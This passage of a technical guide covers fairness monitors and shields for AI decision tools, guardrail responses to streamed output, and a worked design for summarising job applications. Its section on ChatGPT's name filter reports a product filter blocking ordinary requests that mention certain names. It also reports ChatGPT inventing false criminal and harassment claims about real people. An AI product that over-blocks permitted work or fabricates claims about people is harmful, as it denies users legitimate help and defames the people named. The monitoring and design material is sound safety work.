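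Deliberate tests are much quicker. In the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo made different decisions within 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, favouring the white-associated name in 953 and the Black-associated name in 443. Because only the name differed within each pair, the gap of 2.12 percentage points could be placed between 1.82 and 2.43. With the same number of live applicants per group, the first formula would give a margin of 1.9 points either way. But the test used invented candidates, so it can't be used to measure what happened to real applicants.

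A monitor must often decide whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, which is harder than deciding whether there is a gap at all. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, compare two explanations after each decision:

Λ = ln( best fit with a gap above the tolerance / best fit with a gap within it )

The audit stops when Λ is high enough to declare a violation or low enough to declare compliance. When the true gap was close to the tolerance, the audit was often still inconclusive after a realistic number of queries. Access to the model's scores sometimes shortened the audit but helped little in these borderline cases.

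The formulas for the margins also assume that the model's tendency stays the same and that decisions are independent. Suppose a tool accepts 90 per cent of women for one kind of post and 10 per cent for another, and the employer alternates between the two, recruiting for each for months at a time. During the first campaign, the monitor would report a rate near 90 per cent with a narrow margin, although the long-run rate is 50 per cent. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) widens the margins to allow for such slow alternation, but the operator has to supply a limit on how slow it can be. The paper's monitors updated the estimate in less than a millisecond, so the supply of decisions limits monitoring, rather than computing time.

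### FairMon

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026), a tool published in September 2026, makes such monitors easier to write and to read. It extends RTLola, a language for describing what a monitor should compute from a stream of events. An operator can now express demographic parity in one line:

trigger abs(a.prob(given: g) − a.prob(given: ¬g)) > ε

Here a means that the applicant was accepted, g that the applicant belongs to the group, and ¬g that they don't. The monitor issues a warning whenever the condition becomes true. In the older version of the language, a similar rule about error rates required at least five definitions.

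The operator can restrict the calculation to a recent period, such as the last 30 days, so that years of equal treatment don't hide a new problem. When data are scarce, a *prior* steadies the estimate by pulling it towards an expected rate. In the usual formula, a prior of 30 per cent with the weight of ten applicants changes the estimate from one acceptance out of one to (1 + 3) / (1 + 10), or 36 per cent, instead of 100 per cent. The one-line trigger still compares estimated rates without a margin of error, so an operator who uses it as written should expect some alarms caused by chance.

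FairMon also plots the rates live and marks each violation in red. Baumeister and colleagues connected it to the EU's public database of content moderation decisions and examined Google's Play Store in December 2025. Moderation of Italian and English content was consistently more than 90 per cent automated. For German content, the automated share often fell below 80 per cent but approached 100 per cent at weekends. A monthly average would have hidden this pattern.

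FairMon only warns. Changing the decisions requires a controller.

### Fairness shields

A *shield* watches a sequence of decisions and overrides some of them so that a rule holds. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025) describes shields that guarantee the gap is within κ after a fixed number of decisions T, called the *horizon*, for every possible sequence of applicants.

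For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the model's recommendation and a cost c for overriding it. The cost can be the same for everyone or higher when the model is more confident. The shield keeps the gap within κ while minimizing the expected total cost.

#### Working backwards from the horizon

The shield finds this strategy by *dynamic programming*, which starts at the end and works back. Let v be the expected cost still to come. At the horizon,

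v = 0 if the gap is at most κ, and v = ∞ otherwise

The infinite cost turns the fairness limit into a hard one, because no saving elsewhere can make up for a violation. At every earlier point,

v = Σ_x θ(x) × min( v after keeping the recommendation, c + v after overriding it )

where x runs over the possible next applicants, each with a group, a recommendation and a cost, and θ(x) is the probability of x.

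Suppose the eight applicants in the first table already have decisions, κ is 20 points and the horizon is the tenth applicant. The ninth applicant is a woman whom the model recommends rejecting. The tenth is equally likely to be a man or a woman. The model recommends accepting half of the men and a quarter of the women, and overriding the tenth decision has a cost of 1.

- If the shield keeps the rejection, 1 of 5 women has been accepted. A man in tenth place would then have to be rejected and a woman accepted. The expected cost is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625.
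- If the shield accepts her, 2 of 5 women have been accepted, and either decision on the tenth applicant keeps the gap within 20 points. The total cost is whatever it costs to override her rejection.

The shield therefore accepts her if overriding costs less than 0.625, as it might for a borderline candidate, and otherwise keeps the rejection.

Tracing every possible sequence would take exponentially long. But sequences with the same four counters are equivalent from that point on, so the software needs only one table entry for each combination of counters. For T = 100, Cano and colleagues computed the whole table in about one second. In use, the shield looks up each decision in the table. If the estimate of θ is wrong, the shield overrides more than it needs to, but the fairness guarantee still holds.

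#### Results

The researchers tested the shields on classifiers for four standard datasets on income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing, with limits from 5 to 20 points. At the horizon, 44 per cent of runs without a shield violated demographic parity, compared with none of the runs with one.

Some of those violations would have occurred even with an unbiased classifier. If a model accepts each applicant with a probability of 30 per cent, regardless of group, the gap between two groups' acceptance rates after 50 applicants from each will exceed 10 percentage points about 23 per cent of the time. The shield overrides decisions in these runs too, because its rule limits the gap whatever the cause.

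Enforcing parity with a 10-point limit reduced accuracy by less than 9 per cent on average for every dataset. The shields can also enforce *equal opportunity*, which compares acceptance rates only among qualified people. This reduced accuracy far more in some cases, with losses above 50 per cent on the credit data.

#### Repeating the guarantee

An employer that runs a check every quarter needs fairness to hold over more than one horizon. Reusing the same shield each quarter can fail because periods that are each fair can be unfair when combined. Suppose a hiring tool rejects all of the first hundred applicants, one man and 99 women, and accepts all of the next hundred, 99 men and one woman. The gap in acceptance rates is zero within each period, but over both periods the tool has accepted 99 of 100 men and 1 of 100 women.

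*Dynamic* shields avoid this by recalculating at the start of each period with the full history. They satisfied parity in every test run, compared with 95.7 per cent of runs for the reused shield. Some histories still leave no solution. Suppose the limit is 10 points and only two men have applied, one of whom was accepted. If the last applicant of the period is a man, the men's rate will become either a third or two thirds, and no rate for women is within 10 points of both. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) explains that in such cases the shield passes all recommendations through until the next period begins.

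### Energy shields

Suppose a tool gives each interview slot to either a man or a woman, and women must receive at least 40 per cent. So far they have received 40 of 100. If the tool gives the next slot to a man, the women's share falls to 40/101, or 39.6 per cent, so the simplest shield overrides the decision with certainty and gives the slot to a woman. The share is now 41/101, so the shield lets the next slot go to a man. The shield alternates between leaving the tool's decisions alone and dictating them, and if the tool favours men, the women's share will stay just above 40 per cent forever.

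*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a shield that overrides decisions at random instead. An *energy function* gives the probability of an override, which is zero when the share is at a chosen *pivot* and rises as the share moves away. The shield overrides only decisions that would push the share further from the pivot.

The table compares two energy functions with a pivot of 50 per cent. Here μ is the share of slots given to women so far, and the model on its own would give them 30 per cent.

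| Energy function | Chance of overriding a man's slot when μ = 40% | Women's long-run share | Slots overridden in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × (μ − 0.5)² | 4% | 35.7% | 5.7% |
| 1 − exp(−128 × (μ − 0.5)²) | 72% | 45.6% | 15.6% |

With the gentler function, the long-run share is below the floor, although the pivot is well above it.

#### Long-term and short-term guarantees

The long-run shares follow from a theorem. If the model alone gives women a share p, and the operator wants a higher share m, the shielded share converges to m exactly when

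energy at m = (m − p) / (1 − p)

The shield then overrides a fraction m − p of all decisions. Raising the share of women from 30 to 50 per cent therefore means overriding one slot in five. The energy at 50 per cent must be 0.2/0.7, or about 29 per cent, so the pivot has to be above 50 per cent. Convergence is a *liveness* guarantee, because no finite record is enough to prove that it has failed.

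The short-term guarantee limits the probability that the share is outside a tolerated range from L to U after t decisions:

Pr(outside) ≤ exp(−t × (L − m)² / 32) + exp(−t × (U − m)² / 32)

For a range of 40 to 60 per cent and m = 50, the bound is greater than 1 after 100 decisions, so it is no use to the operator. It falls to 5 per cent after about 11,800 decisions. The theorem also requires the model's own share to be within the range, so it doesn't cover the model in the table. Cano and colleagues get more useful figures for the early decisions by calculating the probabilities exactly.

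Both guarantees have versions for two acceptance rates, such as those compared in demographic parity. If the model changes in unknown ways, for instance when the operator replaces it, a steep enough energy function can still keep a single share like this one within a range in the long run, but the share may not converge.

#### Comparison with the earlier shields

The researchers compared three shields on 18 combinations of dataset, group and training method, with 500 people in each run. The table shows the averages.

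| Shield | Gap after a third of the run | Gap at the end | Decisions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 4.3 points | 2.6 points | 24.7 |
| Reused fairness shield | 4.5 points | 3.6 points | 23.5 |
| Dynamic fairness shield | 7.2 points | 7.2 points | 5.9 |

Energy shields ended with the smallest gap, but they overrode about four times as many decisions as dynamic shields. This is partly because all three had a limit of 15 points, but only the energy shields also had a long-term target of 7.5. An operator who only has to meet a fixed limit at set dates needs fewer overrides with a dynamic shield. An energy shield makes more sense when the aim is to keep reducing the gap.

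### Conditional fairness for generated content

Many answers contain no decision that the operator could override. For example, if users ask for stories about surgeons, the operator may want both women and men to appear regularly as the surgeons, without changing any story in which the user specified the character.

*Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs* (Cheng, Ruess and colleagues, 2024) requires each group to appear at least once in every β outputs on a given subject, such as successful business leaders. The rule is conditional because it applies only to outputs on that subject.

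The rule also limits how much the groups' long-run frequencies can differ. With k groups, the rarest group has a frequency of at least 1/β. The most common can have at most what remains after the other k − 1 groups have taken their minimum, which is 1 − (k − 1)/β. The difference is therefore at most

1 − (k − 1)/β − 1/β = 1 − k/β

With four groups and β = 50, the bound is 92 percentage points, so one group could make up 94 per cent of the outputs. With β = 5 it is 20 points, and with β = 4 the groups have to take turns.

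#### Adding an instruction to the prompt

The enforcement software keeps a countdown for each group. A countdown starts at β, falls by one with each relevant output that shows another group, and returns to β when its own group appears. In the paper's example, β is 50 and 47 requests for a business leader all produce an Asian person. The countdowns for the other three groups have fallen to 3, which leaves just enough outputs to show each group once. The software adds an instruction to each of the next three prompts, asking for a white person, a Latino person and a Black person in turn.

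Acting this late minimises interference, but users see 47 similar images first. The method also treats each characteristic separately, so some combinations may never appear. When Cheng and colleagues asked one system for 80 varied images of successful people, the images covered fewer than 40 per cent of the possible pairs of characteristics, such as a particular gender with a particular occupation.

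The experiments used only images. Without enforcement, both genders appeared in about every 5 pictures of business leaders, but women could be absent from 13 to 20 pictures of poor people in a row. The evidence that enforcement works is an example of a more varied sequence, not a measured rate.

Cheng and colleagues say that their definitions extend to text. Applying them would require one classifier to recognise relevant prompts that don't specify a group, and another to identify the group from the finished answer. The second task is harder for text than for pictures, because a story may never mention a surgeon's ethnicity or may have three surgeons. The guarantee holds only if both classifiers work, the model follows the added instruction, and all the servers handling requests share the same countdowns.

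The method suits streaming better than most ways of correcting bias. The instruction is in place before generation starts, so the product doesn't have to hold back any text. Only the prompt check delays the first token, and the product can classify the answer after the user has received it.

### Why a person's result depends on earlier applicants

In the shield example, suppose the ninth applicant is a man whom the model recommends. The shield must reject him, because if it accepted him and the tenth applicant was also a man, no decision could bring the gap within 20 points. If he had applied a week earlier, he might have been interviewed. Two people with identical applications can get different results because of who else applied, which is hard to justify to either of them.

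Penalizing overrides more heavily when the model is more confident reduces the unfairness by concentrating overrides on borderline cases, where the model's choice was nearly arbitrary. Energy shields give many people a small chance of being overridden instead of overriding a few with certainty. This spreads the burden more evenly but makes part of the decision random. Cano Córdoba also describes letting the shield adjust recommendations while a person makes the final decision, although the guarantee then depends on that person following the advice.

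### Whether overriding is lawful

A shield uses a person's group to decide whether to reverse a result, and discrimination law often forbids that kind of treatment. Title VII, for example, bans adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The US Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination, because the numerical gap alone was not strong evidence that the city would have been liable for using the results. Under that reasoning, software that reverses decisions whenever a counter reaches a limit would be difficult to defend.

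Leaving a gap uncorrected is also risky. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes widely used screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. They regard a preference for either group as a failure of equal treatment.

For hiring in the United States, it therefore seems safer to use a monitor to find the gap and then correct the model or the selection criteria for everyone. Shields are better suited to decisions that don't select people by race or sex, such as the main example in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, in which two companies have paid for fixed shares of a website's advertising space.

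### Conflicting definitions of fairness

A shield can guarantee only the fairness definition it was given. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are qualified, and a model accepts exactly those applicants. The model satisfies equal opportunity because it accepts every qualified person, but it has a parity gap: its acceptance rate is 20 percentage points higher for men than for women. A shield could close the gap by rejecting 20 qualified men, but then only 60 per cent of qualified men would be accepted, compared with all qualified women. It could instead accept 20 unqualified women, but then 29 per cent of unqualified women would be accepted, compared with no unqualified men.

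Parity can mean different things. *Fairness Shields* uses the example of a customer service team in a country with two official languages. One rule requires equal numbers of speakers of each language on the team, and another requires equal acceptance rates. If 80 of 100 applicants speak the first language and the team has 20 members, equal numbers require accepting 12.5 per cent of the first-language applicants and 50 per cent of the others.

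Equal opportunity avoids some of these problems but is hard to monitor, because an employer rarely learns whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. An operator has to choose a definition of fairness before using any of these formulas.

### Group data and privacy

Every method in this section requires data on which group people belong to. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that this data may be necessary to detect discrimination, but that collecting it creates a privacy risk. Deleting the data leaves the operator unable to measure the harm, and it doesn't make a model fair, since the model can still infer a person's sex or ethnicity from other details.

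Paired tests with invented candidates need no personal data. To measure what happens to real people, an operator can estimate their groups. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe how LinkedIn does this for race and ethnicity in the United States. Their system combines a small survey of members with a standard estimator based on surname and location. The estimator works roughly as follows:

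p(group | surname, place) ∝ p(group | surname) × p(place | group)

If half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a given neighbourhood, then someone there with that surname has an estimated 75 per cent chance of being Black.

Errors in estimating people's groups usually make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose two groups of equal size have acceptance rates of 40 and 30 per cent, and the estimated group is right 80 per cent of the time regardless of the decision. The monitor will measure rates of 38 and 32 per cent, a gap of 6 points instead of 10. Because the number of decisions needed to detect a gap depends on the square of its size, detection takes almost three times as long.

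Another approach is to collect accurate data but prevent the operator from seeing it. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) presents a design for monitoring hiring tools in which applicants can choose to tell a trusted third party which groups they belong to. Software stores each answer as *secret shares*, numbers that reveal nothing separately. For example, it could split a 1 into 58 and −57, choosing the first number at random. The third party and the employer then calculate the acceptance rates together, without the employer ever seeing any applicant's answer.

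The results can still expose someone if a group is small. If the women's count rises from 4 to 5 on the day that one person applies, the change reveals her sex. Differential privacy, which LinkedIn's system also uses, prevents this by adding noise to the totals. At ε = 0.1, the standard method changes a count by about ten people on average, which amounts to one percentage point for a group of 1,000 but 20 points for a group of 50. Frequent updates are the main benefit of live monitoring, but each one weakens the privacy guarantee. Publishing a new total every day for a year would bring the combined ε to 36.5 by simple addition, which is a very weak guarantee.

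*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) found that people deciding whether to share their data weigh the benefits of fairness monitoring against the risk to their privacy, and that the balance depends on the system's design. If applicants who expect discrimination are less willing to share, the measured gap could be smaller than the real one.

These methods protect individuals by revealing only totals, which is enough for a monitor, but a shield needs each applicant's group when a decision is made. If the groups were estimated, the shield would sometimes override a decision in favour of someone from the wrong group, and its guarantee would apply only to the estimates. Neither a monitor nor a shield can count people who never applied, for example because the advertisement didn't reach them.

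## Responding to a violation and combining the checks

A detector only reports whether an output violates a rule, and the operator has to decide how the product responds. Depending on that decision, the same violation can lead the product to remove one word or end the conversation.

### Four responses

Suppose an assistant is confirming Maria Keller's sick leave to her employer and writes, "She was absent from 3 to 21 March for treatment of bipolar disorder."

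| Response | What the user sees | Harm that remains | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the answer | A letter that breaks off after "treatment of" | Anything already shown, and a hint from where the text stops | The rest of the answer |
| Mask a span | "for treatment of {CONDITION}" | The words around the gap, which still reveal an illness | Usually a word or two |
| Rewrite the passage | "She was absent from 3 to 21 March", after a pause | Hints or new errors in the rewritten text | A vaguer sentence, which may go unnoticed |
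| Withdraw shown text | The sentence appears and then vanishes | Whatever the reader has read or copied | A lost passage, and attention drawn to harmless text |

Stopping the answer works for any rule, because the guardrail doesn't have to identify which words are at fault. When Azure stops a streamed answer, the user keeps the text already received, and the last piece of data includes a marker showing that the filter ended the answer. Microsoft tells developers to check for this marker, since an application that ignores it could present an incomplete answer as a finished one. The operator also pays for the tokens generated before the stop.

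A system can mask a violation only if it knows exactly where the violation is in the text. Amazon Bedrock can block a text, mask part of it, or report a finding without acting, but it masks only sensitive information, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Masking works poorly for bias because a stereotype is usually expressed by a whole sentence. For example, masking the country in a stereotype might leave "People from {COUNTRY} are rarely punctual," which is still demeaning, and the reader can often guess the country.

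Rewriting gives the reader the smoothest text. ABack, for example, goes back and writes a new sentence. But mistakes in rewriting are the hardest to discover, because a user who would complain about getting half a letter probably won't complain about a slightly vaguer one. The operator therefore needs a record of every rewrite.

Products that show text before checking it can respond to a violation by withdrawing the text. Azure's asynchronous option leaves the deletion to the application and sends it character positions for each verdict. The positions are coarse. In Microsoft's example of a blocked answer, the verdict covers characters 65 to 1,056, so the application has to delete nearly a thousand characters or guess which ones matter. An engineering blog post, tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem*, recommends removing the offending passage and telling the reader that text was removed.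 This notice is more honest than a silent deletion, but it confirms to anyone who read the passage that it was sensitive.

### ChatGPT's name filter

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not finish an answer to "Who is David Mayer?" It began to reply, then stopped, deleted the text already on the screen and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). Entrepreneur reported that users couldn't send another message in the same chat and that regenerating the answer brought the error back.

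Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain; Guido Scorza, an Italian lawyer; and David Faber. None of the names caused an error in OpenAI's API, which suggests the cause was a filter in the ChatGPT product, not the model itself.

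#### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI said that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and it fixed the error within days. It also said that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. TechCrunch, in a report quoted by Mind Matters, attributed the flag to OpenAI's internal privacy tools and said the company would give no further details. OpenAI did not explain the other names.

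#### What remains speculation

Many users guessed that a David Mayer had invoked the EU's right to erasure (the "right to be forgotten"). The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported this only as speculation. The film producer David Mayer de Rothschild, the most popular guess, said he had made no such request.

The circumstantial evidence is stronger for two of the other names. Hood had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been imprisoned for bribery. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica noticed the block on his name a few months later. Scorza had written publicly about using EU law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that OpenAI responded by blocking his name.

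No single explanation fits the whole list. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, but he told 404 Media (*Not Just 'David Mayer'*) that he had never sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. Zittrain didn't know why his name was blocked. ChatGPT would discuss Mark Walters normally, even though he is a radio host who did sue OpenAI for defamation.

#### One name, many people

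Even if someone named David Mayer had asked for erasure, blocking the name would have been a poor way to grant the request, because many people share the name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. The teacher would lose the whole answer, even though the pupil isn't the person the filter was meant to protect. A blocked name on a web page could also stop ChatGPT from processing the page.

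#### What has changed since

The block on Turley remained after the publicity ended. In April 2025, the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked ChatGPT who he was and repeatedly got the same error.

In an earlier dispute over a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. The company now publishes its procedure for deciding removal requests in *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. It asks people to identify the detail they object to, link to the chats where it appears, explain why it should be removed and prove their identity. Reviewers weigh the request against freedom of expression and the public interest, considering the person's public role and the age and sensitivity of the information. They do not independently investigate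 disputed facts. Anyone who disagrees with the decision can complain to a data protection authority.

This procedure applies to specific information about a specific person, which is better than using a list of names. But the page does not explain how ChatGPT then suppresses the information, and it describes no recourse for someone with the same name who is mistakenly affected by a block.

### A worked design for job applications

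An employer wants an assistant that summarises job applications for recruiters. The employer has decided that recruiters should choose whom to interview without knowing applicants' names, contact details, health or family circumstances. Each summary begins with a yes or no on whether the applicant meets the essential requirements, then gives the reasons.

One applicant, Jordan Ellis, ran a depot in Jordan for three years. Her covering letter mentions eight months away from work for cancer treatment. Before the model receives the application, software replaces the name, contact details and date of birth on the form with an application number. The covering letter is free text, so it can still contain personal details.

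As in the earlier examples, the model takes 20 milliseconds per token and sentences are 20 tokens long. The summary has ten sentences, so it takes four seconds to generate. The time limits are illustrative, and an operator would set its own after measuring its system under load.

| Check | What it reads | Start | Time limit | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match list | The new sentence | End of the sentence | 5 ms | Mask |
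| Personal-information classifier | The summary so far and the next ten tokens | 200 ms after the sentence ends | 150 ms | Mask, or rewrite if the gap would reveal too much |
| Bias check | The summary so far | End of the sentence | 300 ms | Rewrite |
| Fairness monitor | The record of all summaries | Overnight | Next morning | Alert the people responsible for hiring |

The first three checks must finish before the product releases a sentence. The fairness monitor can run afterwards.

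The exact-match list contains the details from Ellis's form, her referees' names and contact details, and the email addresses and phone numbers of everyone else who applied for the post. Including the other applicants' details catches cases where the system mixes up two applications. The names on the list apply only to this summary, so an applicant called David Mayer would not affect anyone else's summary.

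The classifier looks for details that the list can't contain. A model like Privacy Filter would need extra training to do this, because its eight categories don't include health or family circumstances. The classifier waits for ten more tokens so that it has some of the context that follows.

The bias check is a small language model that looks for conclusions about ability based on group membership. It would flag "She has young children and may struggle with travel", even though the sentence contains no insult or identifier.

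#### Timing

The first sentence is complete at 400 milliseconds. The bias check must finish by 700 milliseconds and the classifier by 750, so the recruiter starts reading within three quarters of a second. These limits meet the no-stall condition. The last sentence appears no later than 4.3 seconds after generation starts.

A rewrite takes longer. If the bias check flags the first sentence at 700 milliseconds, the model has already written 15 tokens of the second. The software discards these too, because they continue from the flagged sentence. The replacement takes 400 milliseconds to write and up to 350 to check, so it appears by 1.45 seconds if restarting the model takes no extra time. The design allows one rewrite per sentence. If the rewrite also fails the check, the product leaves the sentence out and tells the recruiter that it did.

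#### The role of the fairness monitor

The monitor compares the rate of "yes" ratings across groups, using information that applicants volunteered and the employer stores separately from their applications. A gap in these rates doesn't show which summary is wrong, so delaying any of them wouldn't help. The design has no shield because of the legal risks in hiring.

With 40 women and 40 men applying each week, the monitor would take 22 weeks to collect the 880 applicants per group that a single planned check needs to confirm a ten-point gap. Most of the early evidence therefore has to come from tests with invented applicants.

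### When the checks disagree

The simplest rule is to block a sentence if any check flags it, but a false alarm from any one check then blocks an acceptable sentence. If the list wrongly changes 0.5 per cent of acceptable summaries, the classifier 3 per cent and the bias check 4 per cent, the three together will change between 4 and 7.5 per cent of them wrongly, depending on how often their errors coincide.

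Some conflicts between the list and the classifier need a more specific rule. The list contains "Jordan", so it would mask the country in "ran a depot in Jordan" and hide relevant experience abroad. The classifier can use the context to identify Jordan as a place. In this design, the classifier can override the list on single words that have another meaning, but not on full names, email addresses or phone numbers.

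Two checks can also require different responses to the same sentence. Suppose the model writes, "She had cancer treatment and may not cope with night shifts." The classifier would mask "cancer treatment", which would leave the recruiter with an unexplained doubt about night shifts. The bias check requires a rewrite, which should take priority because it can remove the conclusion as well as the diagnosis. The bias check has to run on the original sentence, because the masked version does not show that the doubt was based on an illness.

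### When a check runs out of time

An operator must decide in advance whether to release or withhold text when a check fails to run. As shown earlier, Azure and LiteLLM differ on this. The software company WSO2 gives its gateway an optional setting that lets requests and answers through unchecked when Amazon's guardrail service is unavailable.

Unfiltered text released after a filter failure can be easy to overlook. Azure sends it with the usual success code, so an application that reads only the code will treat the text as checked.

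In the hiring design, as with medical records, it is better to withhold a sentence if any of the first three checks cannot be completed. The software repeats a timed-out check once. If it times out again, the software leaves out the sentence and gives the recruiter a link to a copy of the application with the protected details removed by hand. If the fairness monitor fails, summaries can continue because the monitor can process the stored records later.

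Timeouts also affect some people more than others. If one model-based check in a thousand times out, a ten-sentence summary, which needs twenty such checks, has a 2 per cent chance of at least one timeout, and a twenty-sentence summary has a 4 per cent chance. Applicants with long careers, who are mostly older, have longer summaries and would therefore lose sentences more often. Repeating the check almost eliminates the problem if timeouts are independent, but an overloaded server is likely to fail twice. The operator should record missing sentences by group and make sure recruiters don't interpret a gap as a weakness.

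### Actions that cannot be recalled

If the assistant can also email applicants, the product can't delete a bad sentence after it is sent, the way it could delete one from a recruiter's screen.

A guardrail that checks displayed text may not check emails. Agents act by passing *arguments*, such as a recipient and a message, to a software tool. Amazon Bedrock's filter for personal information doesn't examine these arguments or the results that a tool sends back to the model, according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*. If an assistant on Bedrock used a tool to email Ellis's diagnosis, the filter would neither block nor mask it.

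The hiring design therefore treats an email as a draft. The software runs the same checks on the recipient, subject, message and attachments as on ordinary text, and all the checks must finish. The check against the list is reversed for one entry, the recipient's address, which must match the one on Ellis's form. A person then approves the message, and the system waits ten minutes before sending it. If any check times out, the email stays in the queue.

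The design also needs a rule that no rejection goes out before a person has read the application. Alamdari and colleagues built a monitor called TRAC for rules like this, which govern the order of events. An extended version estimates the risk of a future violation and changes the agent's input or replaces its output before the violation happens. In their experiments, this significantly reduced violations and largely preserved the agents' task performance. For a fixed rule like the one on rejections, a simple block on the send button is more dependable than a forecast. A forecast could still help by prompting the recruiter to read the application before the assistant drafts a rejection.

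Employers have good reason to be strict about messages sent in their name. Alamdari and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's false statements.

### Logs that contain personal data

A guardrail can hide a detail from the reader and still store it. On Bedrock, the optional request log always contains the original, unmasked text. The report that the guardrail returns to the application also includes the original value of each masked detail. AWS provides this value so that the application can use it, but a developer who saves these reports for debugging will accumulate the details that the guardrail was supposed to protect.

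Promising to delete logs also gives incomplete protection, because a court can order a company to keep them. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) describes an order in a copyright case that made OpenAI keep outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including those from private chats. A new order ended this obligation in October 2025, but the logs already saved remained accessible.

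The safest approach is to record less. For each verdict, the hiring system logs the application number, the time, the version of the check, the type of detail, its position in the text and the response, but not the detail itself. Replacing a phone number with a *hash*, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input, would not be enough, because an ordinary graphics card can hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers in under a minute.

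Appeals and audits still require the original text, so the system keeps the unmasked summaries in a separate encrypted store that recruiters can't open. It deletes them on a fixed date, which can't be too early because US rules require most employers to keep application records for at least a year.

### Appeals

Users who triggered ChatGPT's name filter got an error message that gave no reason, and they had no way to object. In the hiring design, a small mark shows the recruiter where something was masked, rewritten or omitted, and the recruiter can ask for a review. The reviewer must be someone outside the hiring decision, because a recruiter who could remove the mask alone would see the diagnosis. The reviewer answers within one working day, before the employer decides whom to interview.

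Applicants have more at stake but usually don't see the summary. The employer should send each applicant a copy and let them correct it. Ellis might notice that the summary omits her three years in Jordan, which no check would flag because an omission contains no forbidden words. If she objects, a person rereads the whole application.

When a reviewer overturns a verdict, the operator adds the case to the test set and looks for others like it. The number of appeals is a poor measure of the error rate because people appeal only against what they notice, so the reviewer should also examine a random sample of summaries that nobody has questioned.

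### Testing the whole system

Testing the four checks separately would miss faults in how they work together, such as a mask that hides evidence from the bias check. The operator needs to run complete applications through the complete system and examine every output, including emails and logs.

Bedrock has had a *detect mode* since April 2025, announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025). It shows what a guardrail would have done without letting it act. This is a good way to count false alarms on past applications, but it can't show whether a rewritten sentence is accurate, because it doesn't rewrite anything.

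**Leakage.** The testers put invented phone numbers, diagnoses and family details into applications and search for them in every output. They also need to look for paraphrases. If n independent tests produce no leak, the true rate is below about

3 / n

with 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent, or 100 leaks a year for an employer with 100,000 applicants.

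**Bias.** Changing only the name on the form tests very little, because the software removes the name before the model receives the application. The testers should vary clues that the software leaves in, such as a mention of a women's football team or a religious charity, and compare the ratings and the wording. They should run each version several times, because random sampling makes the output vary.

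To compare false alarms across groups, people first select summaries that are acceptable without changes. Testers then measure how often the system masks, rewrites or withholds parts of these summaries for each group. They need about 1,140 summaries per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2 and 4 per cent.

To measure answer quality, recruiters compare summaries produced with and without the system's checks, but aren't told which is which. They count relevant qualifications that are missing or wrong. Without this comparison, a system that removed everything useful would still pass the tests for leakage and bias.

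**The slowest 1 per cent.** The testers send requests at the busiest expected rate and record the time to the first released sentence, the longest pause and the total time. If 3 per cent of summaries need a rewrite that adds 0.7 seconds, the average rises by only 21 milliseconds, but most of the slowest 1 per cent will probably be rewritten summaries. In a test of 1,000 requests, that group contains only ten summaries, so a reliable figure requires many more requests. A withheld summary must count as a failure, because counting it as a quick response would make the results look better when broken checks withhold summaries.

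The testers should also switch off each check in turn and confirm that the system withholds what it should. They need to repeat all these tests whenever the operator changes the model, a check or a time limit, since a faster guard with more false alarms could cause enough rewrites to slow the whole system.
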